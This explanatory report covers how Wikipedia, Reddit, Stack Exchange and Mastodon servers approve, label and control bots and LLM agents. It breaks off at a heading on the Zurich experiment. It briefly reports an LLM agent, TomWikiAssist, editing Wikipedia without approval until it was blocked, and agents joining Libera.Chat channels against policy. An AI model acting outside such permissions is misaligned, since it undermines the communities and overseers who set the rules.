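# How online communities govern automated agents among their members

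## What counts as a bot, and who makes the rules in each community

In online communities, a bot is an account or program that posts, edits or otherwise acts on a site without a person deciding on each action. Wikipedia has had bots since 2002. Reddit, the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites and the independent social media servers of the fediverse have them too. On all of these sites, bots work on the same pages as human members, doing jobs such as fixing links, undoing vandalism, posting reminders or removing messages that break a forum's rules.

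Each community has rules about who may run a bot, how it must identify itself, how fast it may work, and what happens to it and its owner when it does damage. Volunteers wrote many of these rules with programs in mind that repeat one fixed task. In 2025 and 2026, communities began to see agents that run on large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and choose their own steps. How well the old rules fit these agents depends a good deal on what the rules count as a bot and who can enforce them.

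### Bots, assisted editing and LLM agents

The English Wikipedia defines bots in detail in its bot policy. As of May 2024, the policy describes bots as making automated changes or actions, and adds that after the launch one can assume "no further need for human decision-making". A common example is a script that searches articles for dead links and replaces each with a working one. Its author decides once how to replace links, and the script may then apply that rule thousands of times overnight. Most of Wikipedia's early bots were scripts, according to *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), a study of how language models affect participation in the encyclopedia.

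The operator is the person or organisation that runs a bot and can stop or change it. For the link script, that is the volunteer who keeps it running on a home computer or rented server. The bot policy treats a bot's account as an alternative account of its operator. According to *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), when Wikipedia's editors react to bots that police edits, they mostly challenge the legitimacy of the norm behind a sanction rather than the sanction itself. This suggests that editors, too, regard a bot as an extension of its owner.

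In assisted editing, software proposes or speeds up changes, but a person decides on each one. A tool might show an editor a dead link beside a suggested replacement and wait for a click. Twinkle, one of the most popular tools, dates from 2007 and lets editors undo vandalism or send a warning in a few clicks. Ahamed, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of Wikipedia's special tags*, counted about 9.8 million edits with Twinkle's tag, a label that records which tool someone used. They traced 7.2 million edits to human editors and 12 edits to official bot accounts, and left the rest uncategorised. The true number of Twinkle edits is higher, because the tag only came into use in 2020.

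The line between a bot and an assisted edit is blurred in practice. *Exploring the Spectrum between Human Editing and Bot Editing with Wikipedia Metadata* (Wang, Ahamed and Matthews, 2026) sorts Wikipedia's tags by degree of automation and places a large portion of the common ones somewhere in the middle, such as those for batch operations that a person starts and reviews. Humans were the first users of some tags that seemed exclusive to bots. An editor who clicks "confirm" on every suggestion without reading it decides in name only, and Ahamed and colleagues note that people in that position have little incentive to overrule the software. Under the bot policy, which considers the pattern of editing, high-speed assisted work may count as bot editing even if a human performs it. In doubtful cases, the Bot Approvals Group, the volunteers who approve or refuse bot tasks on the English Wikipedia,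 settles the classification.

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal. If someone tells an agent to improve whatever Wikipedia articles it finds interesting, it selects an article, looks for sources, drafts a paragraph, saves it and goes on to the next article. It may also reply to people who complain. Nobody approves the individual edits, so the agent is a bot under the policy's definition, just as the link script is. But the person who launched the agent cannot say in advance which articles it will change or what it will write in them, whereas the script's author can describe all of the script's edits in one sentence.

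Text from a language model does not by itself show that an agent made the edit. An editor who asks a chatbot for a paragraph and pastes it into an article is doing assisted editing, because a person chose to save it. Wang and colleagues observe that editing with generative AI remains largely untracked, so Wikipedia's records are of little help in telling the two cases apart.

### The first bots and the present numbers

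In 2002, rambot, one of the first Wikipedia bots, turned United States census data into short articles about towns. The great majority of the English edition's articles on American towns, cities and counties began as rambot articles. Reddit opened in June 2005. The oldest bot account in the data compiled for *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) dates from December 2005, and the first bot comment from February 2007.

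The current number of bots is hard to determine. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, studied almost 25 years of editing on the English Wikipedia and found 2,164 accounts in the category that lists its bots. The list includes inactive accounts, so there are fewer active bots, and the researchers could match only 1,710 of the names to a user ID. Searching for usernames that contain "bot" is unreliable. When Ahamed and colleagues tried it on Twinkle's users, only one of the first five names belonged to a registered bot, and the five included RobotGoggles and NinjaRobotPirate.

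Sun and colleagues counted 3,389 bots on Reddit. They took the accounts from two websites that tally Reddit users' "good bot" and "bad bot" replies, and kept those with at least ten votes. They acknowledge that this probably undercounts covert bots, which may disappear before they collect ten votes. Comparing this figure with Wikipedia's would mean little, because Wikipedia's comes from something like a register and Reddit's depends on user votes. The trend within Reddit is clearer, with the number of active bots peaking during the COVID-19 pandemic and beginning to fall in early 2022. The fediverse has no central register to count from.

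Bots' share of the work is better documented, at least for Wikipedia. The 2025 figures below come from Wikipedia's statistics page as of March 2026, and the 2024 figures come from the same page as of December 2025. The last row adds sister projects such as the database Wikidata.

| | Edits in 2024 | By bots | Bot share | Edits in 2025 | By bots | Bot share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 72 million | 24 million | 33% | 62 million | 11 million | 18% |
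| All Wikipedias | 180 million | 71 million | 39% | 172 million | 47 million | 27% |
| All Wikimedia projects | 597 million | 310 million | 52% | 517 million | 201 million | 39% |

*Wikipedia at 25*, a Pew Research Center overview (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026), puts bots at nearly 40% of edits in 2024, which fits the figures in these rows for all language editions together but is too high for the English one. Reeves and colleagues cite a figure of about 15% from earlier research. Between the two years shown, bot edits on the English Wikipedia fell by more than half, while human edits rose from 48 million to 51 million. The cause is unclear, but a small number of bots make a disproportionate share of all bot edits, so the end of one or two big jobs might explain the drop.

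### Who holds power in each community

The nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation hosts Wikipedia, but the volunteer editors of each language edition write its rules, so bot policy may differ between editions. On the English Wikipedia, editors set policy through open discussion, aiming for consensus. Anyone may take part, but few people do. More than 40 editors joined the discussion behind the March 2026 guideline on machine-written text (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*), while Wikipedia's statistics page listed about 37,000 people with more than five edits in the preceding month. Reeves and colleagues found that a shrinking core of editors does a growing share of the governance work, so the people who write and apply bot rules are a small fraction of the people they affect.

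Some of these volunteers have technical powers that ordinary editors lack. Administrators can block accounts, delete pages and protect pages from editing; the English edition had 813 of them in March 2026. Bureaucrats, a much smaller group, assign the bot flag, which marks an account as automated and loosens some of the software's limits on it. They do this at the request of the Bot Approvals Group, whose members need the community's approval. If a bot strains the servers, its operator must follow any directions that system administrators give.

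Reddit is a company whose site consists of thousands of forums, or subreddits, each with its own volunteer moderators. The moderators write their forum's rules, remove posts and ban accounts from the forum. The company sets the rules for the whole site and can close a forum. It also controls the API (application programming interface), the channel through which outside programs read and post. In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge for API access, and it kept the charges despite protests from users. According to Sun and colleagues, new submissions by bots fell to almost nothing just after the charges took effect that July, then partly recovered.

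Reddit's members have also written their own guidelines for people who run bots, called the "Bottiquette". AutoModerator, a bot that checks posts against rules that each forum's moderators set, began as a community project, and Reddit made it an official tool around 2015. It has since posted more than 600 million comments, and its activity is now about ten times that of all the other bots in the study combined. Sun and colleagues interpret this as growing centralisation of automated work on the site, although each forum's moderators still choose the settings.

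Stack Exchange, also a company, runs a network of question-and-answer sites, of which Stack Overflow, for programmers, is the best known. The company owns the software and sets policy for the network. Members of the established sites elect volunteer moderators, who can delete posts and suspend accounts. Members earn points when others vote for their posts, and those with enough points can help moderate by editing other people's posts or voting to close questions. Each site has a companion "meta" site where members propose and debate rules. A rule on automated answers can therefore start with the members of a single site, but the company can overrule it.

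Nobody holds a comparable position in the fediverse, which consists of thousands of independently run servers that exchange posts with one another. Each server has an administrator who decides who may hold an account there and under what rules. Many servers use the software Mastodon. According to its documentation, moderation always applies locally. Administrators can freeze or suspend an account on their own server, but for an account elsewhere they can only change what their server's members see and receive. If another server causes constant trouble, they can defederate from it, which means they stop exchanging posts with it altogether. Administrators can share lists of servers to block, but each chooses whether to use them, so a bot that one server blocks may continue to operate on another.

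### Why bots have rules of their own

The English Wikipedia expects more of a bot than of a new human editor, who can simply start editing. Its bot policy gives three reasons: bots can edit far faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a malfunctioning or misused bot may cause severe disruption.

The Cebuano Wikipedia, written in a language of the southern Philippines, grew from almost no articles in 2010 to 5.3 million in 2020, close to the 5.9 million that the English edition had accumulated since 2001. Seets and colleagues attribute growth like this to bots, and name Lsjbot, which the linguist Sverker Johansson built to create articles in Cebuano and Swedish. They add that the Cebuano edition has relatively few active users. A bot can therefore produce far more text than a community's members can check.

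Bot edits get less scrutiny for two reasons. The operator does not review each edit before it goes live, and other editors are less likely to see it afterwards, because the bot flag hides an account's edits by default from "recent changes", the running list of new edits. Hiding them keeps the list usable for the people who watch it, but this is reasonable only if somebody has checked the bot first, which is a large part of the case for requiring approval.

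Bots can cause severe disruption largely because they work quickly and with little scrutiny. A newcomer who misunderstands a rule may spoil a handful of articles before somebody objects, while a script with the same mistake repeats it on every matching page. These risks don't depend on how the program works inside, so the policy's reasons apply to an LLM agent as much as to a script. An agent's errors may be harder to clean up because they can differ from page to page. A faulty script tends to make the same error everywhere, so whoever finds one instance knows what to search for.

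These reasons suit an encyclopedia best, where a bot can overwrite other people's work. On Reddit or a Mastodon server a bot mostly adds posts of its own, and the likelier harms are clutter and members who take it for a person. The powers that a community can use over a bot are nevertheless much the same everywhere:

- Admit: allow or refuse a bot before it acts.
- Label: mark the account so that members can see that it is automated.
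- Limit: cap its speed, or confine it to certain tasks and pages.
- Stop: block the account or withdraw its permission.
- Hold someone responsible: make the operator answer for the damage and repair it.

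## Approval before a bot may act

The English Wikipedia has the most elaborate approval process of the four communities. Its bot policy requires approval before a bot may edit pages, upload files, create accounts or take any other action that the site's software logs. The bot's operator files a public request, and the Bot Approvals Group decides on it after a discussion and usually a short trial. On Reddit, the company decides without a public discussion. Stack Exchange has no comparable approval for bots, and each fediverse server has its own arrangements.

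### What an applicant has to show

Wikipedia's policy requires the operator to demonstrate six things about a bot:

- It is harmless.
- It is useful.
- It does not consume resources unnecessarily.
- It performs only tasks for which there is consensus.
- It carefully follows the relevant policies and guidelines.
- Its messages to users and its edit summaries (the short notes that accompany each edit) are appropriate and informative.

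The policy sets no numerical standard for harm or usefulness, so reviewers have to judge each case. Consensus is often the hardest requirement to meet because a bot can work flawlessly and still be rejected if other editors don't want the job done. Applicants therefore link to discussions in which editors supported the task.

How much proof of consensus operators need depends on the job. The approved request *Full date unlinking bot* was for a bot to remove links from full dates (day, month and year) in more than 650,000 articles. Its operator could point to an earlier consensus that articles should not link such dates unless the dates were relevant to the subject. For a job of that size, it makes sense to settle the argument first, since undoing the work would take another 650,000 edits. The operator of BattyBot, who wanted to repair one kind of faulty citation on about 1,300 pages, linked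 only to an entry on a list of editing tasks.

According to the policy, consensus among a small group on a little-read talk page has frequently caused controversy once the wider community noticed it. Reviewers therefore often ask applicants to post a notice where the affected editors are likely to see it.

Under the policy, the applicant should also be an editor in good standing who can show experience with the kind of task the bot will do. Someone who has never edited Wikipedia has a weak case, even if the program is good.

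The members of the Bot Approvals Group have experience writing and running bots. To join, an editor posts a statement on the group's talk page and advertises the discussion on four other pages. After seven days, a bureaucrat who took no part in the discussion closes it. Members who do nothing related to bots for two years lose their membership after a week's notice.

### A request from filing to decision

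*Bots/Requests for approval/BHGbot 9* (2021), an archived request, shows how thorough the process can be. Editors can put a banner on an article to flag bare URLs, which are references that consist only of a web address. The banner may remain after somebody fills in the references, and BHGbot's operator wanted to remove these leftover banners automatically.

BHGbot's operator filed the request on 19 August 2021. The standard form has fields for the task's purpose, degree of automation, programming language, source code, relevant discussions, schedule and number of pages affected. The bot was to run without supervision, first on about 1,650 pages and then on roughly 50 more each week. The operator got the 1,650 figure by comparing the 7,362 pages that carried the banner with a list of all pages that still had bare URLs in their references.

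The form also has room for a step-by-step description, and this is the part that other editors examined most closely. On each page, BHGbot was to:

1. Check that the page has the banner, and skip it otherwise.
2. Count the references that editors have individually tagged as bare URLs.
3. Count the bare URLs in references that nobody has tagged.
4. Skip the page if either count is above zero.
5. As an optional extra, look for bare URLs outside the references, for example in a list of external links, and skip the page if there are any.
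6. Remove the banner and save the page with a summary that explains the change.

The operator had not written the program yet. Testing would be slow, and the operator did not want to spend hours on it before knowing whether the task had support in principle.

The first question came 13 minutes after the filing, when a member of the Bot Approvals Group asked what would happen if someone had repaired a reference but forgotten to delete its individual tag. The bot would count the tag and wrongly skip the page. The operator found 12 pages with both the banner and an individual tag and checked them all. Only one resembled this case, and the operator fixed it by hand. The operator also argued that a mistaken skip matters less than a mistaken removal, because a skipped page keeps its banner.

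Step 5 led to a longer dispute. One experienced editor argued that the banner covers every bare URL on a page, so the bot must not remove it while any remain. Another editor and the reviewer read the banner's text as covering only references. The operator thought the extra check was too cautious but agreed to include it. The reviewer authorised a trial of 50 edits less than a day after the filing.

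The extra check made the program harder to debug, and the operator completed the trial only on 18 October, after a reminder. In one of the first six edits, the bot wrongly removed the banner from "Treasurer of the Household", which step 5 should have prevented. The operator traced the mistake to a few missing characters in a search pattern, fixed the pattern, and found no wrong removals in the remaining 44 edits. The operator also ran the program on all 7,920 pages that had the banner by then, without saving any edits, and published the code and a list of the 1,424 pages that the bot would edit.

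Eleven days later, the reviewer questioned three of the pages. On one, a reference consisted of a web address followed by a tag indicating that a better source was needed. On another, somebody had used a citation template but typed the web address into the title field. The operator replied that neither was a bare URL under Wikipedia's written definition, which covers only references without any accompanying information. The reviewer thought they fitted the definition "in spirit" because a reader would see only an address.

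This raised the question of whether a program should do the job at all. The bot policy generally bars unsupervised bots from making context-sensitive changes, those that would normally need a person's attention, such as correcting spelling. The reviewer wondered whether removing the banner was one of these and asked three other members of the group for a second opinion. The operator objected that nobody had challenged the definition in August, before the coding began, and asked the group to decline the request if it wanted different criteria. The request was denied.

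Little of this discussion was about the code. The participants mostly argued about what the banner means and what counts as a bare URL. Wikipedia's editors had never had to settle these questions while people removed the banners one by one, but a bot has to apply the same answers to every page. The public request exposed the disagreement before the bot had edited more than 50 pages.

While the request was pending, someone removed a few hundred of the banners by hand in about ten days. The operator remarked that a quick job with AutoWikiBrowser, a tool for assisted editing, would have been much easier than applying. If honest applicants often conclude the same, the approval process pushes them towards methods that get less review.

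Most tasks are less contentious than this one. BattyBot's operator filed *Bots/Requests for approval/BattyBot 80* (2023) on 3 December 2023, asking to correct references to the *Australian Dictionary of Biography*. On 14 December a member of the group called the task straightforward and authorised 25 edits. The operator reported them complete the next day, and the group approved the task without further discussion.

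Other requests stall. *Bots/Requests for approval/DoggoBot 10* (2023) proposed to replace links to AMP pages, which are stripped-down copies of web pages for mobile phones, with links to the originals. Within six days the operator received permission for a 50-edit trial, and three weeks later wrote that the work might take some time. On 31 December a member of the group asked whether the trial was still running, and by May 2024 the operator had reported no result. The group can mark such requests as expired.

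When the group approves a task, any bureaucrat may give the account the bot flag, and the operator can start. An applicant who disagrees with a refusal can appeal on the noticeboard for bots, where editors can also ask the group to re-examine a task it has approved.

### What a trial can prove

A trial of 25 or 50 edits is small compared with the jobs that follow it. If the trial pages are a random sample of all the pages the bot will edit, simple statistics are enough to work out how much the trial can prove.

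Suppose that the bot makes an error on a proportion *p* of pages. The chance that it gets through *n* edits without an error is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean trial at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation on the right is called the rule of three. It works because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small, and e^(−3) is about 0.05. For 50 edits, the rule gives 6% and the exact formula gives 5.8%. A bot that damages nearly 6% of the pages it edits would therefore still have about a one in twenty chance of passing a 50-edit trial without an error. If it then edited 10,000 pages, it might damage about 600 of them.

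The table applies the exact formula to the three requests with known trial sizes. The last two columns assume that every edit in the trial was correct.

| Request | Pages to edit | Trial edits | Highest error rate at 95% confidence | Bad edits at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BattyBot 80 | 1,300 | 25 | 11.3% | about 150 |
| BHGbot 9, after the correction | 1,424 | 44 | 6.6% | about 95 |
| DoggoBot 10 | perhaps hundreds of thousands | 50 | 5.8% | about 5,800 per 100,000 pages |

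These are upper limits, and the true error rates may well have been close to zero. A trial reveals common faults more reliably than rare ones. A fault that affects one page in ten has a 99.5% chance of showing up at least once in 50 edits. That chance falls to 64% for a fault that affects one page in fifty, and to about 5% for one page in a thousand. BHGbot's faulty search pattern was found within six edits.

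Larger trials would help, but they soon become impractical. To show with 95% confidence that a bot goes wrong on fewer than one page in a thousand, its operator would need about 3,000 correct edits in a row. That is more than twice as many pages as BHGbot was due to edit in its first run. Somebody would also have to check every edit, and the Bot Approvals Group consists of volunteers. For a job on 650,000 pages, 3,000 edits would be a small part of the work, but an error rate of one in a thousand would still mean 650 bad edits. The policy lets the group extend a trial if problems arise, but it does not tie the length of a trial to the size of the job. DoggoBot got the same 50 edits as BHGbot for a task perhaps a hundred times larger.

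The calculation also depends on what counts as an error, and more trial edits could not have settled that question. BHGbot made one wrong edit out of 50 by the operator's definition, but four, or 8%, if the reviewer was right about the three disputed pages.

Trial pages are not always a random sample. BHGbot's operator chose pages that another bot had recently worked on, because many of them were likely to have leftover banners. This was a sensible way to find test cases quickly, but those pages may be more similar to one another than to the rest, so the trial may have missed unusual layouts.

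Small trials are easier to defend when reviewers have other evidence about the bot. If the operator publishes the code, reviewers can read it and look for cases that the trial missed. A run without saving, like the one that produced the list of 1,424 pages, shows in advance which pages a bot will change, and anyone can check a sample of them. Both methods work because a script does the same thing every time it runs on the same page. An LLM agent may not, so reviewers would have to rely more on its trial.

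### Tasks and operators

The policy requires the group to approve each task separately. An operator whose bot has permission to remove deleted categories from articles needs new approval before it may remove deleted files. Small changes do not need a new request. For instance, a bot that archives old discussions for one group of editors may start archiving them after 30 days instead of 60, but the operator should probably file again before it archives another group's discussions.

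The requirements that a bot be useful and that editors agree with what it does have to be judged for each job. An operator's skill at repairing citations is little evidence that the community wants links removed from dates. Operators divide their work into many separate requests. BattyBot's request to repair citations was number 80 in its series, and the group still asked for a trial of 25 edits.

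The policy quotes an editor who compares approval to a driving licence. Someone who drives without a licence can get into trouble even if they drive well, and a licence does not entitle anyone to speed. The comparison explains why the group objects to unapproved bots that have done no harm, and why it can revoke an approval. It is misleading in one respect, because a driving licence lets its holder drive anywhere, while a bot's approval covers only a particular task.

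Approval by task also limits what the group has to judge. It has no authority over operators or their behaviour, which Wikipedia handles through its general procedures for resolving disputes. In practice, though, a good record can shorten the approval process, and a poor record or none can end it early.

The approval system depends on someone being able to describe the bot's task in advance. A request should state "precisely what the bot will do", and reviewers compare the bot's later edits with that statement. For BHGbot, six steps were enough to describe the task. If a request for an LLM agent gave its task as "improve articles about chemistry", reviewers would have very little to compare its edits with.

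### Quicker and stricter procedures

The group can approve a request quickly, without a trial, if the task duplicates an existing one or is both technically simple and uncontroversial. It is more likely to do so for an operator it trusts. It can also quickly decline a request, for example when a new editor proposes a task that is controversial or that the group has often turned down.

Bots with administrator rights face a stricter procedure because they can do more damage, such as deleting pages or blocking accounts. Their operator must already be an administrator, so the community has vetted the person as well as the task. Before filing the request, the operator must show in a widely read forum that the community wants the bot. Without that support, the group reviewing the request puts it on hold or refuses it.

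The group then examines the program. It recommends that operators of these bots publish their code, and any member of the group or any administrator can demand to see code that an operator has kept private. For the trial, the bot can run without its administrator rights, so that it goes through its steps but cannot carry out the sensitive ones, or it can run on the operator's own account with its actions clearly marked. Finally, the bureaucrat who receives the request for the bot's rights must make sure that enough editors knew about the discussion and supported the outcome. Under the policy, bureaucrats make this kind of judgment only for this type of bot.

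Mass creation of articles also needs approval, even if a person reviews each page. The policy sets no exact threshold, but nobody opposed a suggestion of "anything more than 25 or 50". The group may require the applicant to consult the wider community first. Applicants can avoid flooding the encyclopedia by creating pages in small batches, or by putting drafts in a separate area where other editors review each one before it becomes an article. Both methods still require a request, but they may make support easier to win.

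Some automated work needs no approval:

- Programs that only read Wikipedia, since they make no logged actions. They must still respect the rules on server load.
- Brief tests on pages meant for experiments, such as the sandbox, as long as the edits are few and infrequent.
- Bots that edit only their own user pages or those of their operator, unless they cause disruption.
- Most user scripts, which change how Wikipedia's interface looks or works for one editor.
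- Assisted editing at an ordinary pace.

These exemptions let a newcomer develop a bot before asking permission to use it on articles. Someone who is unsure whether their assisted editing needs approval should file a request. Some tools, such as AutoWikiBrowser, have their own approval mechanism, and using them for work that amounts to bot editing requires bot approval as well.

### Reddit

On Reddit, approval has mostly concerned access to the API. A developer registers an app with the company and receives credentials that identify the program whenever it connects. For many years, anyone with an account could fill in a short form and have working credentials within minutes.

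In November 2025, Reddit introduced its Responsible Builder Policy and closed self-service registration. Developers must now describe what they want to build and get Reddit's approval before they have access. Registration also gives Reddit a basis for the App label it puts on automated accounts.

Unlike Wikipedia's review, Reddit's is meant to establish who is using the company's data and for what, which matters commercially because Reddit charges for heavy use. Developers deal only with the company, and other members cannot question an application or look at a trial before the bot starts posting. There is also no public archive where later applicants could see why Reddit refused earlier ones. The process is quicker for an uncontroversial bot because nobody has to gather support for it, but Reddit's members have no say in which bots join them.

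Moderators can ban a bot from their own forums even if Reddit has approved it. A bot can remove posts or ban people in a forum only if the moderators invite its account to become a moderator with those powers. Reddit also has a platform for apps that run on the company's servers. The company reviews these apps before listing them publicly, and moderators then choose which to install. For these apps, the approval process comes closer to Wikipedia's combination of technical review and consensus.

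Registration controls only programs that use the API. An agent that operates an ordinary web browser can read pages and type into the comment box with only a username and password. The company may forbid this, but it has to detect the agent to enforce the ban.

### Stack Exchange and SmokeDetector

Stack Exchange issues keys that identify programs using its API and allow them more requests per day. To write anything on the sites, a program also needs a member's authorisation to act through their account. Unlike a Wikipedia approval request, neither step involves a trial, agreement from a group of volunteers, or asking whether the site's members want the bot.

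SmokeDetector, the best-known bot on the network, therefore had to earn acceptance in other ways. A volunteer group called Charcoal runs the bot, which scans new and edited posts across the network's sites for signs of spam, such as suspicious phrases or web addresses, and reports likely cases in chat rooms. People there say whether each report was right. If they agree that a post is spam, they can flag it, and the post disappears once it has enough flags.

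In 2017, Charcoal began to let the system cast some flags through the accounts of members who had volunteered them. The group explained the plan on the network's main meta site and asked for comments. It also used SmokeDetector's past reports to estimate how accurate the automatic flags would be. People had already judged thousands of these reports, so the group could test a rule on far more cases than a 50-edit trial provides, without acting on any posts. The system cast fewer flags than deletion required, so people still had to agree before a post was deleted.

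Charcoal thus did much of what Wikipedia's policy requires by describing the task, seeking consensus and testing the program. But it did so by choice, and its members had a good reputation to protect. A less careful group could have skipped these steps. The network relies on its moderators, who can suspend an account after a bot has acted, and on the company, which can revoke a key.

### Fediverse servers

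The Mastodon software has no separate approval step for bots. Any member can generate an access token in the account settings, and a program with the token can post from the account. Administrators who review new accounts can ask applicants what they plan to do, but a person can turn an existing account over to a program later.

Some servers have added their own rules. Hachyderm, which many people in the technology industry use, and datasci.social, a server for data scientists, are among those that require permission or verification for bots. Datasci.social also limits how often bots may post. A server with a few thousand members can manage this informally, without an equivalent of the Bot Approvals Group, because its administrators can read a short description of a proposed bot and talk to the person behind it. The rules may be just as strict as Wikipedia's, but much depends on the judgment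 of one or two people. For several years bots also had their own server, botsin.space, which stopped accepting posts in December 2024.

Once a bot has an account on any server, people on other servers can follow it, and it can reply to them, without their administrators' approval. Even a careful approval rule therefore protects a server's members mainly from bots run by other members of that server.

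### Operators who do not apply

An approval rule works best if the people it covers know that it covers them. The May 2024 text of Wikipedia's bot policy does not mention language models. The guideline that editors adopted in March 2026, as Adair reported, concerns machine-written text in articles, not the approval of bots. An operator who thinks of bots as scripts might therefore conclude that the policy does not cover LLM agents, although its definition of a bot includes them.

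In March 2026, editors blocked TomWikiAssist, an LLM agent, for running unapproved bot scripts. According to Gizmodo, the agent admitted that it had not filed for approval. In discussions that spring, The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts, some editors thought the rule against bot-like editing already covered agents, while others pointed out that an agent can edit at the pace of a person. Every bot that makes logged actions must seek approval, however fast it edits. But other editors have less reason to check whether an agent has approval if it edits slowly.

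Libera.Chat, a chat network that many open-source software projects use, forbids bots from joining a channel without permission from the channel's operators, the people who run it. The network also assumes that a language model may take any action that the software around it allows, whatever its instructions are. An agent that can join channels by itself is therefore a risk even if nobody has told it to join one. Staff may ban software that people tend to configure in ways that make it likely to break the rule.

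By July 2026, people were still connecting agents built with OpenClaw and Hermes, two programs for running LLM agents, although these policies together forbade them. According to the minutes of Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026), several emails from the agents' operators suggested that they knew of the policy but believed it did not apply to their software, so the problem could not be put down to simple ignorance. Before the meeting, someone had proposed an update to the network's FAQ.

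## Disclosure: how members can tell a bot from a person

A label on an automated account helps members decide how much weight to give its posts, whether to reply, and where to complain when something goes wrong. Disclosure is separate from approval, since members may fail to recognise an approved bot, and an unapproved bot may declare itself, as TomWikiAssist did. Wikipedia, Reddit and Mastodon all have labels for bots, but differ in who applies them and how much a reader can learn from them.

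### Names, user pages and the flag on Wikipedia

A bot's name is the disclosure people see most often on Wikipedia, because it appears beside every edit in a page's history. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, the name should identify either the bot's function or its operator's main account, and it usually ends in "Bot". The name alone does not prove that an account is a bot, since people can also choose usernames like RobotGoggles. It also does not appear if the bot edits while logged out, so new bots must use a check that prevents them from saving anything unless they are logged in.

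On Wikipedia, a bot's user page must prominently identify the operator's own account, describe the bot's tasks, and state whether the bot runs automatically or with manual assistance, how often it runs and at what rate. Someone who finds a bad edit can reach the operator by clicking on the bot's name and then on the operator's. Operators must be willing to answer questions on Wikipedia itself, because email may reveal people's identities and other websites may require them to register.

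Operators should not use the bot's account to reply to messages about the bot. This is easy to follow when the bot is a script, because a script can't hold a conversation. But an LLM agent can answer complaints from its own account, and editors may then never reach the person who could stop it.

A bot that edits at the request of other editors must verify who is asking and publicly name that person, usually in the edit summary, so that readers can trace the edit to whoever decided on it.

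The bot flag is mainly for the software, which hides flagged edits from the default list of recent changes. An approved and openly declared bot therefore attracts less attention there than an undeclared one. Edits by a bot without the flag stay visible, even if its name and user page identify it as a bot.

### Reddit's App label

For most of Reddit's history, disclosure was a matter of custom. The community's Bottiquette encouraged developers to put "bot" in the account's name, but many did not. On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a standard label for bots in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026).

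Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) describes two labels for automated accounts on Reddit. Apps built on Reddit's Developer Platform, which runs them on the company's own servers, get the label "Developer Platform App". Other automated accounts that have registered or that Reddit has identified get the label "App". Reddit already labelled the content that platform apps posted, and on 31 March it was due to move the labels to account profiles. If a label appears only there, readers have to click on a commenter's name to see it. But Social Media Today described the new labels as tags in the stream of posts, which readers would see without clicking.

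Reddit asked developers to register their existing apps and notified the accounts it had already identified as automated. Apps registered before the end of June could qualify for a bounty for moving to the Developer Platform. According to Postpone, which sells a post-scheduling tool, Reddit's Responsible Builder Policy requires all automated accounts to register and label themselves. Reddit still has to find any accounts whose operators don't come forward.

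Accounts that are only partly automated are harder to classify. PPC Land gives the example of a moderator who writes every comment by hand but uses a script for repetitive moderation work. That account could receive the App label. Huffman acknowledged this grey area, but he also promised that anyone who saw the label would know they were "interacting with a machine, not a person". That would be false for this moderator's comments. Reddit encourages people to use separate accounts for automation and personal use, which would solve the problem. Wikipedia's policy already tells bot operators to do this.

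Reddit does not label chatbot text that a person posts, and each forum decides whether to allow it.

### The "Automated" mark on Mastodon

On Mastodon, account holders label their own bots by ticking a box in the profile settings. Fedi.Tips' *Why are some accounts marked “Automated” on Mastodon?*, a page from a guide for newcomers, describes the label as a courtesy for accounts that no human monitors. The software doesn't check whether the label is accurate.

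Mastodon sends the bot mark to other servers as an account type. In ActivityPub, the protocol that fediverse servers use to exchange posts, an ordinary account has the type "Person", and Mastodon changes this to "Service" when the owner ticks the box that marks the account as automated. Other Mastodon servers that receive the profile can then show the mark to their members. Other fediverse software may display it differently or ignore it. A bot's owner can inform people on thousands of servers with one setting, but administrators of other servers cannot correct that setting if it is wrong.

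Fedi.Tips regards the mark as a good sign because it shows that the owner chose to be open about the bot. It also recommends looking for a link to the owner's account. Owners sometimes post or reply through their bots, but the guide advises readers to assume that nobody is monitoring the bot's account.

Some servers require disclosure that is elsewhere a courtesy. Hachyderm's *Bot and Post Automation* requires every bot on the server to tick the box that marks its account as a bot and to complete the server's verification. Almost all bots must also add the hashtag #hachybots to every post so that members can filter them out. Administrators may exempt an approved bot from the hashtag if it benefits the community and its account is clearly marked. They can limit or ban bots that break the rules.

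Hachyderm distinguishes bot posts from human posts mostly by whether a human composed them, so a scheduled post is not necessarily a bot post. An LLM agent that writes its own posts is clearly a bot by this standard. Reddit's systems instead look for technical signs of automation, so they may have trouble telling an agent from a scheduling tool.

### What a label leaves unsaid

A reader who knows that an account is automated may still know very little about it. The table compares what other information the three systems provide.

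| | Wikipedia | Reddit | Mastodon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Operator's account, on the user page | Reddit has contact details; the label gives no name | Only if the owner adds a link |
| What it is for | Tasks, schedule and rate | Not in the label | Not in the mark |
| How far a person supervises it | "Automatic" or "manually assisted" | Not in the label | Not in the mark |
| Which language model it uses | No such field | Not in the label | Not in the mark |
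| What its instructions are | Task description only | Not in the label | Not in the mark |

Wikipedia's disclosure is the fullest, and it is nearly sufficient for a script, especially if the operator also publishes the code. It is less sufficient for an LLM agent, whose behaviour depends on its model and instructions, because the operator can change both overnight without updating the user page. The term "automatic" also covers both an agent whose operator reads every edit within the hour and one whose operator has not looked at it for a week.

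*Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a test of a fact-checking agent on YouTube. The agent's account was called "SU Sleuth", with "SU" secretly standing for Stanford University, and its profile identified it as an AI agent. Viewers could therefore tell that they were arguing with a machine, but not who had built it or that the researchers were testing whether it could influence people's views.

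Operators could put a short label beside an agent's name that links to a page identifying the operator, the model, the task and the point at which a person checks the work. Publishing the agent's exact instructions is riskier, because people who read them may find it easier to manipulate the agent. A summary of the task and its limits would avoid much of that risk, but members would have to trust the operator to summarize accurately.

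### The Zurich experiment

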